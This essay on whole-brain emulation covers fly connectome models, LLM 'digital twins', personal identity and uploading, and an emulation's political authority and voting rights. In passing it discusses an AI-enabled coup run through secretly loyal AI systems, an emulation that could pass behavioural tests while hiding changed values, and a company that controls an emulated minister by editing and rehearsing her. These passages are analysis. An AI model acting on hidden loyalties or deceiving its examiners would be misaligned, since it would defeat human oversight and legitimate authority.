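The most successful whole-brain model so far is of the fruit fly. In 2024, Philip Shiu and colleagues turned a wiring diagram of more than 127,000 neurons and 50 million synapses into a working model. It gives every neuron the same electrical properties. Each neuron adds up its inputs, slowly leaks charge, and fires when the total passes a threshold. A connection's strength is its number of synapses multiplied by a constant. This constant is the same for the whole brain and is the only number the researchers fitted. They chose it so that stimulating the fly's sugar sensors made a neuron that extends its mouthparts fire at about 80% of its maximum rate.

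The researchers then predicted which neurons would respond to various tastes and touches, which would trigger feeding or grooming, and what would happen if they silenced particular neurons. Experiments on real flies matched 91% of 164 predictions. (This summary of the results comes from the 2025 report, which Shiu also co-authored.) This is impressive for a model with one fitted number. But the tests mostly covered two well-understood circuits, for feeding and for cleaning the antennae, and the model has no learning, hormones or spontaneous activity. Even genetically identical flies also have lasting quirks, such as a habit of turning left, and the tests didn't check whether the model reproduced those of the fly it was based on.

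In March 2026, Eon Systems released a video of a virtual fly that walks towards food, stops to groom and then eats. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* reported the company's claim that it had connected a complete emulation to a virtual body. The company's own technical account, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), is more modest. The team combined Shiu's brain model with existing models of the fly's visual system and its body, which has 87 joints in the model. The program passed information between brain and body every 15 milliseconds. A real fly has over 1,000 neurons that carry commands down from the brain, but the virtual one used only a handful, and the team chose by hand how strongly each affected movement. Separate controllers trained to imitate real flies moved the legs. The visual system was "somewhat 'decorative'" because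 it had little effect on behaviour.

To test how much of the behaviour in this kind of setup comes from the fly's brain, Bing Wen Brunton's team at the University of Washington connected a model of the worm's 300 neurons to a virtual fly body. The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models* reports that the fly walked after the team used deep reinforcement learning, a form of trial-and-error training, to translate the worm's signals into leg movements. The neuroscientist Srinivas Turaga said any random network might do the same if it were connected the way Eon had done it. Shiu, now the company's head of engineering, partly agreed and said Eon's virtual fly was "not a full blown copy of a fly".

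The criticism applies mainly to the walking. The taste and grooming circuits had passed Shiu's earlier tests without a body, and the worm experiment doesn't undermine those results. But it means a lifelike video is poor evidence of a faithful copy, because a trained controller can make almost any brain look competent.

The problem recurred in September 2026, after the release of a fly connectome that includes the nerve cord. People posted videos of virtual flies that seemed to play video games. Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, examined the code behind several of these demonstrations and concluded that nobody had uploaded a fly. The person who made the Beat Saber demonstration acknowledged that the fly had trained heavily on one track and couldn't play others. In other demonstrations, a flexible program added on top of the connectome produced most of the behavior.

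### What the wiring diagram leaves out

A connectome records how many synapses connect each pair of neurons. Mineault notes that it omits details such as the exact strength and delay of each synapse and the electrical properties of each neuron. Most connectomes also contain little information about neuromodulators, the chemicals that change how whole groups of neurons respond. Eon Systems points out that hunger, arousal and mating state change how a real fly reacts to the same stimulus, and its virtual fly largely lacks such states.

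Scientists have had the worm's wiring diagram since 1986, but they still can't emulate the worm. Zanichelli and colleagues describe an experiment in which a team stimulated neurons in the worm's head with light and measured how signals travelled between 23,433 pairs of neurons. The signals often didn't follow the paths predicted from the wiring, partly because neurons also release chemicals that act at a distance.

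Size is not the only reason a mouse is harder to emulate than a fly. Mineault notes that flies' brains have very similar wiring, which determines much of what they do, whereas the mammalian cortex depends more on learning. One mouse's connectome is therefore a worse guide to another mouse than one fly's is to another fly. Teams are now working on samples of ten cubic millimetres, which is 2–3% of the mouse brain, and the best recordings follow about a million neurons at once, just over 1% of the mouse's total. Light scatters in brain tissue, so no foreseeable microscope could record every neuron in a living mouse. Zanichelli and colleagues suggest learning how structure predicts activity in small animals, where researchers can measure both, and then applying the result to larger brains.

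### Whether a preserved brain would still hold memories

This strategy works only if the structure contains the information. Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie (2025), in *What are memories made of?*, surveyed 312 neuroscientists, of whom 33 specialized in the physical basis of memory and 279 had taken part in a computational neuroscience conference. About 70% agreed that long-term memories consist mainly of lasting changes in connections and their strengths, rather than in finer molecular details. But only 46% agreed that someone could in principle read a specific memory from a static snapshot of the whole brain that included every biomolecule, and 32% disagreed.

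The survey also asked about brains preserved with aldehyde-stabilised cryopreservation, which fixes the tissue chemically and then cools it. The median estimate was a 41% chance that such a brain would keep enough information to decode at least some long-term memories, and about a 40% chance that a preserved brain's structure could in theory be enough for a successful emulation.

The answers behind the first of these medians were split, with clusters around 10% and 75%. Fewer than one in ten of the people contacted responded, and those who find the topic silly may have been less likely to respond. "At least some" memories is also a low bar. An emulation of a minister could meet it without remembering her election promises, and few voters would accept that emulation as their minister.

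The median respondent expected scientists to emulate a worm around 2045, a mouse around 2065 and a human around 2125. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* gives an earlier estimate for human emulation, "likely a few decades away".

Advanced AI could bring these dates forward considerably. The first worm connectome cost about $16,500 per neuron in today's money, while recent zebrafish projects cost about $100 per neuron, partly because AI does most of the tracing. Schons's *Building Brains on a Computer* reports a 2023 Wellcome Trust estimate that scanning a mouse brain would cost $200–300 million and that human correction of the tracing would add $7–21 billion. Nearly all the money would pay for correction, which AI is learning to do. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, the newest methods already make correcting a cubic-millimetre sample about as cheap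 as scanning it. If that held for a whole mouse brain, the total would fall to around half a billion dollars.

AI would help less directly with the other steps, because software can't recover information that the scan never captured. But AI might learn to infer a neuron's behaviour from its structure, or design better instruments. The survey closed in October 2024, and a forecast that reaches to 2125 depends heavily on how much of the research AI takes over. If AI does make emulation arrive sooner, it will have come before uploads, the reverse of the order in Bostrom's story of the transcending upload.

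### Imitations that need no brain scan

A much easier way to copy someone is to give a language model records of what they have said. In 2024, Joon Sung Park and colleagues had an AI interviewer talk to 1,052 Americans for about two hours each. They then gave each transcript to a language model and asked it to answer survey questions as that person would. Because people don't always answer consistently, the participants took the survey twice, two weeks apart. The models matched people's answers about 69% of the time, while the participants matched their own earlier answers about 81% of the time. Dividing the first figure by the second gives the study's headline accuracy of 85%. Models given only a person's age, sex, race and politics scored 71% on the same measure, so these general facts accounted for a good part of the accuracy.

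Accuracy on familiar survey questions evidently doesn't carry over to everything else. In 2025, Tianyi Peng, Olivier Toubia and colleagues built "digital twins" from people's answers to hundreds of earlier questions and compared the twins with the people across 19 new studies. The correlation between a twin's answers and the person's was only about 0.2 on average, and the twins' answers varied less than the people's. Detailed personal data helped predict how people differed from one another, but didn't help much in predicting a particular person's exact answers.

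Better language models will probably improve these scores, but Zanichelli and colleagues identify a limit. In their example, a model trained on someone's diary could reproduce the writer's style and opinions very well. If asked about a childhood memory that wasn't in the diary, though, it would probably invent one. A true emulation would find the memory or report that it had none. A diary contains far less information than the writer's brain, so many different minds could have produced the same pages.

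### When a likeness becomes the person's mind

Between a chatbot that knows someone's age and a perfect emulation lie any number of intermediate cases. Better records improve the chatbot, and fewer errors improve the emulation. It is tempting to put them all on one scale and look for the point where an AI that resembles someone becomes that person's mind, but "fidelity" can mean at least three things:

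- *Fidelity of behaviour*: the copy does what the person would do.
- *Fidelity of values*: the copy wants what the person wants, and would make the same sacrifices for it.
- *Fidelity of experience*: the copy is conscious, and its experiences are like the person's.

A copy can act more like a person while preserving less of what drove that person's decisions. Suppose Nathan Reeves, the leader of the AI-enabled coup, leaves two copies of himself, a language model trained on every order he ever gave and a partly damaged brain emulation that forgets names and speaks haltingly. His generals question both for a month and agree that the language model is far more like him. Then a defeated rival offers to share power, which never happened in Reeves's lifetime. The language model extrapolates an answer from what he said in other situations, while the emulation decides with whatever remains of his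 ambition and fear. The generals had tested behaviour in familiar situations, where the language model had the advantage.

Values affect control most directly, because they largely determine which goals a ruler sets. Behaviour matters too, since a copy that wanted what Reeves wanted but couldn't give a coherent order would control nothing. Some differences in behaviour, such as a stammer, wouldn't change who rules, though a new attitude to elections might.

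Values are also the hardest of these to check before the copy uses its power. Behavioural tests can miss them, especially if the copy knows what its examiners hope to see. Copying the brain's mechanism is better evidence that her values were preserved, but only if the copy includes the parts that produce motivation. Neuromodulators strongly affect motivation, and current brain models mostly leave them out. An early emulation of the minister might therefore remember her whole campaign but no longer care about anything she had promised. Her values might also change after a successful copy, which is a separate problem.

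This is a problem for people who hope that emulations could make the arrival of advanced AI safer. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* examines using them to scale up "trusted human cognition during a critical period". That trust would depend on the copies keeping the values that made the original person trustworthy. An emulation that could do all the person's work but had lost those values would be about as hard to trust as any other powerful AI system.

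Conscious experience has much less to do with who is in control. *Biostasis* describes a dispute between researchers who think reproducing the brain's computations would be enough to produce experience and others who think the hardware's parts would have to interact physically as a brain's do, which an ordinary computer's don't. If the second group is right and the emulated minister feels nothing, she would still sign the same laws and the police would still enforce them. Most people who fear an AI takeover don't think it matters whether the AI is conscious, and it would be odd to apply a stricter standard to emulations. Experience matters for other questions, such as whether anyone is there to enjoy the minister's long life, whether switching her off would wrong her, and perhaps whether she is the same person as the woman who died.

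There is probably no single point at which a likeness becomes someone's mind. For questions about control, a reasonable standard is that a copy's choices should differ from the person's no more than the person's own choices differ from one month to the next. Participants in Park's study contradicted about a fifth of their own answers within two weeks, and nobody concluded that they had become different people. Sandberg and Bostrom similarly suggest that a brain model might count as an emulation if its errors are smaller than the brain's natural noise.

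However, this standard can't be a simple average over all her choices. A copy of the minister might agree with her on 99% of decisions, including every tariff and appointment, but disagree about whether to leave office after losing an election. That one difference would give the country a different kind of ruler, even though the copy would be excellent by most measures.

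## Whether an emulated person inherits the original's authority

Suppose a trade minister dies, and the next day an emulation of her that makes the choices she would have made asks to chair the weekly meeting. A colleague objects that voters chose *her*, and that this is a program that resembles her. The emulation replies that it is her. Whether it is the same person and whether it holds her authority are separate questions, though people tend to assume that it should have the job if it is her and shouldn't if it isn't.

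### What makes someone the same person

Philosophers use "same person" to mean one and the same individual, which is stricter than "exactly alike". *Mind Uploading* (Chalmers, 2014) describes a twin who matches Chalmers molecule for molecule. If someone killed Chalmers and spared the twin, Chalmers would still be dead. So even a perfect emulation might not be the original person. Whether it is depends on what it takes for a person to continue to exist.

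On a *bodily* account, a person lasts as long as a particular living body or brain. Olson, in *The Central Dogma Of Transhumanism*, argues that people are material things, and that a material thing can survive having all its parts replaced gradually but not all at once. Sending a description of a thing doesn't move the thing, so scanning a minister doesn't move her into a computer. The scan may destroy her or leave her unharmed, but either way the computer runs someone new.

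On a *psychological* account, people survive through overlapping chains of memory, intention, belief and character, known as psychological continuity. The emulation remembers the minister's campaign and intends to keep her promises because she did, so on this account it is the minister. The account has difficulty with branching, in which two or more successors continue one person at once. If technicians load her scan into two computers, the two emulations have equal claims to be her, but they can't both be her because they are two separate people.

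The usual reply is that psychological continuity preserves a person only when there is no branching. Olson thinks this is arbitrary, because a second copy in another room has no effect on the first. The rule also implies that a physically harmless scan could end someone's existence. If the minister gets up from the scanner while an emulation starts up next door, both are psychologically continuous with her, so neither is her. If Martians were secretly scanning and copying people right now, each person copied would cease to exist without anyone noticing. A *closest-continuer* account avoids this result by saying that a person survives as whichever later being is most closely continuous with them. The minister would then be the person in her original body if that person is alive, and the emulation otherwise.

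Walker (2011), in *Personal Identity and Uploading*, compares people to plays. Shakespeare's handwritten *Hamlet* is lost, but we can still read the play because it is a *type* and each copy is a *token*. Similarly, a destructive scan ends the token (this particular body) but preserves the type (the memories, beliefs and character). Losing the token is still a loss, which Walker thinks explains why most people wouldn't use a machine that destroys their body and rebuilds it on Mars just to save three weeks of travel. But the loss can be worth it, as when someone will have a massive stroke within hours and must choose whether the damaged original or a healthy replica survives. Most people Walker asked preferred the replica.

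Olson points out, though, that a pattern, like a number, doesn't wake up, change its mind or do anything. Only a particular copy, or token, can sign a law, so even if the minister's type survives, her colleagues still have to decide which token, if any, gets her job. Goldwater argues in *Uploads, Faxes, and You* that uploading is possible only if a mind is an abstract object of this sort, and that a person could then have as many instances as a book has copies.

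In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), which shaped most of this debate, Derek Parfit argued that identity isn't what matters in survival. Suppose surgeons put the two halves of someone's brain into separate bodies and both halves work well. The original person can't be identical to both survivors, and there is no good reason to say they are one rather than the other. But the original has the same relation to each survivor that we have to our future selves, and Parfit thought we should care about this relation. On this view, the minister should be as glad of a faithful emulation as of her own recovery, whether or not the emulation is strictly her.

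Olson doubts that emulation preserves what matters. Suppose kidnappers scan someone, start an emulation, and let the victim choose which of the two will be tortured. If emulation preserved what matters, a selfish victim would have no preference. Olson would much rather the kidnappers tortured the emulation, and suspects most people would agree. The example is powerful, but Walker's stroke example supports the opposite conclusion, which suggests that people's reactions depend heavily on what they stand to lose.

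The table applies each account to three procedures, assuming that the emulation is faithful and conscious.

| Account | Destructive scan | Gradual replacement of neurons | Copying while the original lives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bodily | She dies | Disputed; she probably dies once too little living brain is left | She survives in her body; the copy is someone new |
| Psychological, without branching | She survives as the emulation | She survives | Neither is her |
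| Closest continuer | She survives as the emulation | She survives | She survives in her body |
| Type and token | The type survives, the token ends | The type survives; the token is disputed | Both are of her type; only the original is the same token |
| Parfit | What matters survives | What matters survives | What matters survives in both |

Professional philosophers are divided on personal identity. Chalmers cites a 2009 survey of 931 philosophers in which 34% leaned towards a psychological account and 17% towards a biological one. The survey had no question about uploading, but it had one about a machine that destroys a person and builds a duplicate out of new matter. 38% of respondents considered this survival, while 31% considered it death.

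### Replacing a brain one per cent at a time

The best-known argument that people could survive uploading starts with the gradual case. Surgeons replace 1% of Dave's brain each month with silicon circuits that do exactly what the old tissue did. After 100 months none of the original brain is left, and Dave has behaved normally throughout. Chalmers argues:

1. Each month's Dave is the same person as the previous month's Dave.
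2. If that is true for every month, then the Dave of month 100 is the same person as the original Dave.
3. So the Dave of month 100 is the original Dave.

Premise 2 only applies the rule that if *a* is *b* and *b* is *c*, then *a* is *c*. Premise 1 is plausible because 1% seems too small a change to end anyone's life. The steps can be as small as a single neuron, so someone who rejects Premise 1 would have to say that replacing one neuron can kill a person.

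The argument has the same form as the puzzle of the heap, in which taking one grain from a heap of sand always seems to leave a heap, but taking enough grains does not. Perhaps survival also comes in degrees, and Dave slowly dies over the eight years, though no one could name the month of his death. Chalmers replies that our brains replace their matter all the time, so on this view we might also be slowly dying in ordinary life.

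Turner and Schneider (2020), in *Could You Merge With AI?*, imagine a product called Merge, which moves all of a customer's mental functions to the cloud over five years. If people are essentially their brains, the customer dies once too little of the brain is left, even though something still answers to the customer's name. No experiment could show whether this had happened, because an upload with the same memories would sincerely insist it was the same person. Turner and Schneider therefore recommend "metaphysical humility". They want regulators to make companies disclose the dispute over identity, as drug makers disclose side effects, and they advise using implants that support living brain tissue rather than replace it.

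Chalmers's reply about ordinary life is less effective against a bodily account. Olson suggests in a footnote that a material thing has to do much of the work of keeping itself in existence. A living brain takes in food and oxygen and rebuilds itself, whereas surgeons build Dave's circuits and put them in. This difference between metabolism and Merge is real, but it isn't obvious that it should matter so much. *Selective Optimism about Mind-Uploading* (2024) discusses a middle position, on which people might survive gradual replacement but not destructive scanning and copying.

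Chalmers then speeds up the process. If Dave survives replacement over years, he should survive it over hours, then minutes, then seconds. Instant destructive uploading is the limit of this series, so perhaps he survives that too. A critic can accept everything except the last step. If carpenters replace a ship's planks one at a time, we usually say it is the same ship, but if they build a duplicate from scratch, we say it is a new one. The intermediate stages may be what preserves both the ship and Dave.

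An opposing argument holds that the upload is not the original person. Suppose a scan leaves Dave unharmed, so that there is now a BioDave and a DigiDave. It seems clear that DigiDave isn't Dave, since Dave is sitting next to the scanner. But if DigiDave isn't Dave when the body survives, why would destroying the body make him Dave? Schneider uses Robert Sawyer's novel *Mindscan* to make a similar point in *Would You Survive a Merger with AI?* (Nautilus, 2019), an excerpt from her book. In the novel, Jake Sullivan, who has an inoperable brain tumour, pays a company to transfer him into an android. He then wakes up in the scanner, still ill, and realises that the healthy Jake is someone else. Schneider argues that a person has to follow a continuous path through space and time, and only the man in the scanner does.

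Chalmers finds strong arguments on both sides. He leans towards optimism and is reasonably confident about gradual replacement, but would hesitate before a destructive scan. This uncertainty is a good reason for the minister to think carefully before she uploads, but it doesn't mean a country must wait for philosophers to agree before deciding who runs the trade ministry.

### Authority passes between different people

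An emulation doesn't have to be the same person as the minister to hold her office. Human control of civilisation has always passed from one person to another, through elections, inheritance, appointments and wars. Being the same person wouldn't be enough either, since a former president is the same person who once commanded the army but no longer has the authority to do so.

A head of state who is copied while still alive is a good test case. Suppose doctors scan a president as a precaution before surgery, two years into her four-year term. The scan doesn't harm her, but because of a clerk's mistake, the emulation starts running that afternoon. Both remember taking the oath of office, and both know the nuclear codes.

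Nearly everyone would say that the woman in the hospital bed is still president, including many who think that she has also survived as the emulation. The office can have only one holder, she held it that morning, and she hasn't died, resigned or lost it in any way the constitution recognises. Her aides should change the codes, since the emulation presumably remembers them. On the psychological account with its ban on branching, neither she nor the emulation is the woman who took the oath, so the country has had no president since about three o'clock, a conclusion no court would accept.

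Now suppose the legislature had passed a law beforehand making the emulation acting president during the operation, as a vice president might be. The emulation would then hold the president's powers until she woke up. The law would have settled who was in charge without anyone having to change their mind about personal identity.

If the president dies in surgery and no law lets her emulation succeed her, the vice president takes over. The emulation could reasonably argue that voters chose a particular judgement and set of promises, and that it has both while the vice president may have neither. But voters agreed to a president who would age, sleep and leave office, not one who might run a hundred times faster or make copies of herself. They also can't easily check whether the emulation still wants what she wanted. A better theory of identity couldn't answer much of this objection, but a law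 that the public had debated and accepted in advance could.

*Mindscan* shows how far legal rights can depart from what most readers think about identity. Before his scan, Jake Sullivan signs agreements that give his possessions, including his house, to his android copy. The original loses his legal identity and lives out his days in a colony on the moon. Schneider thinks this man is still the true Sullivan and the android is an impostor.

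Walker argues that society has a practical reason to adopt psychological continuity as its public rule of identity. Suppose the law held instead that a person ends when the body does. McCoy, who believes he would survive replication, could murder his rival Hatfield and then step into a replicating machine that destroys his body. The man who stepped out would legally be a new person with no crimes to answer for. The example is convincing about guilt, and probably about debts and promises, but authority doesn't have to follow the same rule. A state could hold an emulated minister to her contracts and still require her to stand for election again.

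Whether an emulation counts as a new person matters for term limits. The US Constitution bars anyone from being elected president more than twice. If each emulation is a new person, a popular president could serve two terms, upload, and run for two more, unless the minimum age of 35 were counted from the upload. A state could prevent this by counting the original's terms against the emulation, whether or not it believed the original had survived uploading.

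Legitimate succession is different from human control. A parliament could lawfully hand the presidency to an AI system with no human ancestry, which would be a legitimate transfer to AI control. Nathan Reeves took power in a coup and had no legitimate authority, but his rule was human control. To classify an emulation's rule, we need to know whether the emulation counts as human and whether it actually makes the decisions. On the descent criterion, if a lawfully appointed emulation of the president makes its own decisions, its rule is human control even if the president is dead.

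To inherit a dictator's authority, an emulation mostly needs to be obeyed as he was. Reeves holds power through AI systems that are secretly loyal to him. If he dies and an emulation takes his place, it inherits his power only if those systems accept it as him, which depends on how the engineers specified the loyalty. Systems that check for a password or for Reeves's way of thinking would obey the emulation, but systems that check for a heartbeat wouldn't.

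### One vote per mind or one vote per original

Branching causes more trouble in elections than in any single office, because elections count people. Suppose a country has 1,000,000 biological voters and one emulated voter, who makes 1,000,001 copies of herself. If each mind gets one vote, she and her copies have 1,000,002 of the 2,000,002 votes, two more than all the biological voters combined. If each original person gets one vote, she and her copies share one of 1,000,001 votes, or about 0.0001%.

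If an emulated person and all her copies each made one new copy a day, there would be 1,048,576 of them after 20 days, enough to outvote a million biological voters if each had a vote. In a close election, she would need far fewer. If the million biological voters split 51% to 49%, 20,001 emulated votes for the losing side would reverse the result. Parents also create voters, but that takes about 18 years, and children don't reliably vote as their parents do.

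The forum post *3. Uploading* proposes "One Upload, One Vote", a rule that counts votes by original biological individual. Someone who uploads destructively passes their vote and rights to the upload, and if the upload makes copies, they all share them. An original who is still alive also shares them with the copies. The post leaves open how to divide the vote. The copies could each cast a fraction, or they could hold a small election among themselves to decide how to cast the whole vote.

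A strong argument for this rule is that it stops anyone from gaining a majority by copying themselves. But if a thief steals a scan and runs 999 copies, an equal split would leave the victim with a thousandth of a vote. The rule also looks less fair as time passes. After fifty years, the copies may have different jobs, friends and politics, and may remember the original's life only vaguely. A million copies who pay taxes and disagree with each other would still share one vote because of what the original did fifty years earlier.

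Another approach is to give every mind a vote but control the creation of new minds. The post suggests that the advantages of being digital, including duplication, may need to be forbidden or to come with costs and close supervision. A state could also make new copies wait before they vote, as children do. A delay wouldn't prevent a takeover by someone patient, but it would give copies time to become different people and everyone else time to respond. One commenter on the post points out that no electorate has ever included every human, since there have always been rules about age, citizenship and so on. A rule about copies would be another restriction of this kind, though the stakes would be unusually high.

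### What the law says now

No legislature seems to have written its rules with emulations in mind, so an emulation's status depends on how courts would interpret language written for other purposes. The European Union's AI Act requires that "natural persons" be able to oversee high-risk AI systems effectively. It doesn't define that phrase, which lawyers use for human beings as opposed to companies. The Act defines an AI system as a machine-based system that operates with some autonomy and infers from its inputs how to generate outputs such as decisions. An emulated minister fits that definition rather well, so a court would probably treat her as a system to be overseen rather than as a person who may oversee one.

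For certain uses of remote biometric identification, such as matching faces on camera against a database, the Act generally requires at least two natural persons to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. If courts accepted emulations as natural persons and counted an official and a copy made that morning as two people, the pair would meet this requirement. That would defeat its purpose, because they would tend to make the same mistakes.

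Several US states have gone further and denied AI legal personhood. Idaho's 2022 ban is a single sentence that also covers animals, inanimate objects and features of the environment, and it doesn't define artificial intelligence. Utah passed a similar ban in 2024. A bill introduced in Ohio in 2025 would declare AI systems nonsentient and prevent them from marrying or owning property. Its definition of AI is broad enough to include any software that can simulate humanlike cognitive functions, which nearly describes an emulation. A court that followed the text would have to deny the minister personhood too, although the sponsors were presumably thinking of chatbots.

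Gradual replacement is harder to classify. Most US states define death in terms close to a model law under which a person is dead once all functions of the entire brain have irreversibly ceased. By month 100, Dave has no biological brain, so under a literal reading he might be legally dead while still speaking in public. His lawyer would argue that the functions never ceased, because silicon now performs them, and this seems like the better reading. But if a court accepted that argument, the lawyer for an emulation running on a server could make much the same one.

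### When someone else owns the emulation

The discussion so far has assumed that the emulation is free to do what it wants. In practice, someone would own the computers it ran on, and might also own the emulation. Bradley and Saad (2025), in *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment*, describe Emma, an emulation created in the 2080s by a company called OpenMind. Emma starts as an average of brain scans from thousands of volunteers, and the company adjusts her until she thinks coherently. She is therefore not a continuation of any one person, so there is nobody whose office or vote she could inherit. One Upload, One Vote would give her either no vote or some share in thousands of votes.

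OpenMind then tries to make her safe by aligning her, which means giving her goals that suit its purposes. It puts her in false situations where she seems to have escaped and could copy herself or kill her enemies. If she chooses wrongly, it erases her memory, changes her settings and tests her again. It induces stress or fear whenever she has an unwanted thought, until she stops having it. It finds that she does office work best when she believes she has just woken from a nap after a nice holiday, so it keeps returning her to that state. It also gives her an aversion to reflecting on her own values. One stage lasts about ten million years for Emma and just under two years for the company. Eventually OpenMind releases her, with special editions for armies and totalitarian regimes.

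Bradley and Saad argue that this treatment plausibly wrongs Emma in at least ten ways: creating her for such a purpose, destroying many versions of her, making her suffer, and deceiving, brainwashing, surveilling, exploiting, confining, stunting and disenfranchising her. Each would be a serious wrong if done to a human, and they stipulate that Emma is conscious and has the abilities of a normal adult. OpenMind would have to justify all ten and show that it wasn't harming her in some way that humans can't imagine. Bradley and Saad conclude that there is a strong presumption against creating and aligning such beings until someone solves these problems, though they don't say that ethical alignment is impossible.

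The company might reply that it can compensate for the harm by giving Emma plenty of pleasure. Bradley and Saad doubt that companies would pay for this, since most people buy the cheaper meat even when the animal had a worse life. Compensation also doesn't generally justify a wrong. Having supported a colleague's pay rise, for example, doesn't justify punching her. And pleasure for the final Emma doesn't compensate the earlier versions that OpenMind deleted.

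The same methods would work on an emulation of a particular person. Suppose a company hosts an emulation of the trade minister, whom the government has lawfully confirmed in office. Before each important decision, the company runs a thousand copies of her through a simulated version of the meeting, finds a briefing and mood that lead her to approve the treaty it wants, and starts the real meeting with both. If she begins to suspect something, it restores last week's version. The company decides what she signs, even though she remembers her campaign, believes in her work, signs the treaty sincerely and may be, by every psychological test, the woman voters chose.

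By Chin and colleagues' definition, the company controls the trade ministry because it sets the goals and reliably achieves them. If its directors choose which treaties she approves, this is human control by people nobody elected. If they have left the choice to an AI system that selects her briefings and edits her memory, it is closer to AI control exercised through a human mind. OpenMind's process is already largely automated, although engineers still identify which of Emma's thoughts to remove.

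This makes it hard for emulations in power to be both safe and in charge. Someone who can reset the minister's values can stop her from becoming a tyrant, but can also govern through her. If nobody can reset them, she holds her office as fully as any human minister does, and other people have to restrain her by the usual means, such as courts, elections and colleagues who can refuse. Those means work less well against a minister who thinks a hundred times faster than the judges. A state could divide the power to edit or pause her among several independent bodies, and require her informed consent or a public court order for any change. The minister could then plausibly be in control of her ministry, as long as no single owner controlled those bodies.

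## How the values of emulated populations could change

Suppose the trade minister's scan was perfect, so her emulation starts work with all of her values, including her intention to step down if she loses an election. Even if the law forbids anyone to edit her without her consent, her values could still change. Value drift is change over time in what a person, lineage or population cares about, whether or not anyone endorses it. The values of biological politicians drift too, but at an ordinary pace, and there is only one of each politician.

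### What could change an emulation's values

The simplest cause is time. An emulated minister running at 1,000 times human speed would live through 4,000 subjective years in a four-year term. Hanson (2016) treats this speed as typical in *The Age of Em*, an economist's forecast of a world run by emulations ("ems"). He expects minds to grow less flexible with experience, so that within a few subjective centuries an em can no longer compete with younger ones and has to retire. At the minister's speed, three centuries would pass in under four months. Nobody has observed a mind that old, so whether she would become wise, rigid or strange is a guess. She would also talk mostly to other fast minds, because a one-minute conversation with a human voter would take up nearly 17 hours of her time.

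She might also edit herself. The AI safety researcher Anna Salamon compares the brain to "spaghetti code", programmers' name for a program so tangled that changing one part breaks another. Removing the minister's fear of hostile questions might also weaken the fear that keeps her from taking bribes. The edited minister then decides on the next edit, so small changes can add up. In *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, a talk based on joint work with Carl Shulman, Salamon warns that edited brains "can become inhuman fast". Hanson assumes that ems can make only a limited set of tweaks, because brains are too complicated for anyone to reorganise usefully, in which case the danger from self-editing would develop more slowly.

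Selection can change a population's values without changing any individual's. If employers make more copies of ems who like overtime, the average em will like overtime more. Merging two minds can also change a population's values, because the merged mind may want things that neither of the original minds wanted.

The owner of the hardware can change values fastest, by applying the same edit to every copy in an afternoon. Thieves could do the same, and Hanson expects most ems to fear "mind theft", which could lead to torture or slavery. Eckersley and Sandberg (2014) argue that openly published emulation technology would probably be safer if the computers can be kept secure, but might be more dangerous if insecurity is deep and unavoidable. They tentatively think security is achievable.

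Bostrom (2004), in *The Future of Human Evolution*, agrees that uploads could prevent copying errors by checking each copy against the original before running it. But this doesn't stop a mind from maturing, learning, picking up new ideas or adding new abilities, any of which could change what it wants.

### The mindless outsourcers

Bostrom's paper is an attack on the idea that evolution can be trusted to lead somewhere good. In one of its two scenarios, which Bostrom calls "The Mindless Outsourcers", competition gradually takes uploaded minds apart:

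1. Some people upload and make many copies of themselves.
2. Researchers learn to isolate parts of an uploaded mind, such as its ability to do arithmetic, and connect them to parts of other minds.
3. Modules that follow a common standard can work with more partners, so they earn more, and standard modules spread.
4. Uploads start renting modules instead of using their own abilities. They begin with arithmetic, move on to language, and end with "executive modules" that scan their goals and make their personal decisions for them.
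5. Some uploads still prefer to do things for themselves. They resemble people who grow their own vegetables, which is pleasant but inefficient, and over time they lose out to uploads that outsource.
6. The economy ends up full of modules and huge complexes of modules, and perhaps none of them is conscious.

This society could be richer and cleverer than ours, but there would be no one in it to benefit. Bostrom objects to that absence, not to machines replacing biological humans, since he thinks it makes no fundamental moral difference whether a mind runs on neurons or silicon. The modules would be like companies, which we value for what they do for people and close without regret when they stop being useful, except that there would be no people for them to serve.

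Step 3 is doubtful because a module for mathematics might work well only with the language module it developed alongside. In that case, the most efficient bundle of abilities might still be about the size of a human mind. Bostrom acknowledges this, but sees no compelling reason to expect it once engineers can copy modules at will and connect them in ways that brains can't. Step 6 also needs more support, because a complex of modules might be conscious in its own way. The argument is still strong enough to support Bostrom's claim, which is only that we can't rule the scenario out.

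This scenario is awkward for the descent criterion. Each module is copied from part of a person's brain, so it descends from a human mind even on the strict reading, which requires that the mechanism itself be copied. At step 4, the uploads still exist and the executive modules serve their goals, so this could still be human control. By step 6, there may be no one left whose goals the modules serve, and it would be strange to call this human control just because the modules were copied from human brains.

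### All work and no fun

In Bostrom's other scenario, minds stay conscious but lose nearly everything that makes life worth living. People enjoy jokes, music, sport and friendship partly because these tastes helped their ancestors survive and reproduce. In an economy of uploads, the fittest worker might be one who doesn't mind doing dull work without a break.

One hope is that fun could survive as a form of display. A peacock's tail is a handicap that only a healthy bird can survive with, so it is good evidence of health, and human art and humour may work similarly. Bostrom gives three reasons for doubt. Many such displays exist to attract mates, but uploads reproduce by copying. Uploads could also prove their qualities with fewer resources by letting an auditor inspect their minds, much as a bank now asks for statements instead of looking at a customer's watch. Finally, many displays aren't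 worth having, such as the potlatch ceremonies of the Kwakiutl people in the American Northwest, where rival chiefs publicly destroyed great amounts of wealth.

Uploads with human tastes could run out of resources and die out, or they could keep everything they own while their share of total resources shrinks towards zero. The second outcome is easy to miss because nobody gets poorer or breaks the law, but the shrinking share matters most for who controls the long-run future.

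### Who gets copied in *The Age of Em*

Hanson describes a similar economy in much more detail, and is far more cheerful about it. To see why wages would fall, suppose hardware for one em costs $100 a month and an em accountant earns $5,000. Anyone who rents hardware and runs another copy of the accountant gains $4,900 a month, so people keep making copies until the wage falls close to the cost of the hardware. Rare talents stop earning high wages because copying makes them common. Hanson estimates that almost all wages would come within about a factor of four of hardware costs once there are ems of 1,000 different people and 1,000 useful tweaks to their minds. These ems would be poor but not hungry, since comfortable virtual surroundings cost very little.

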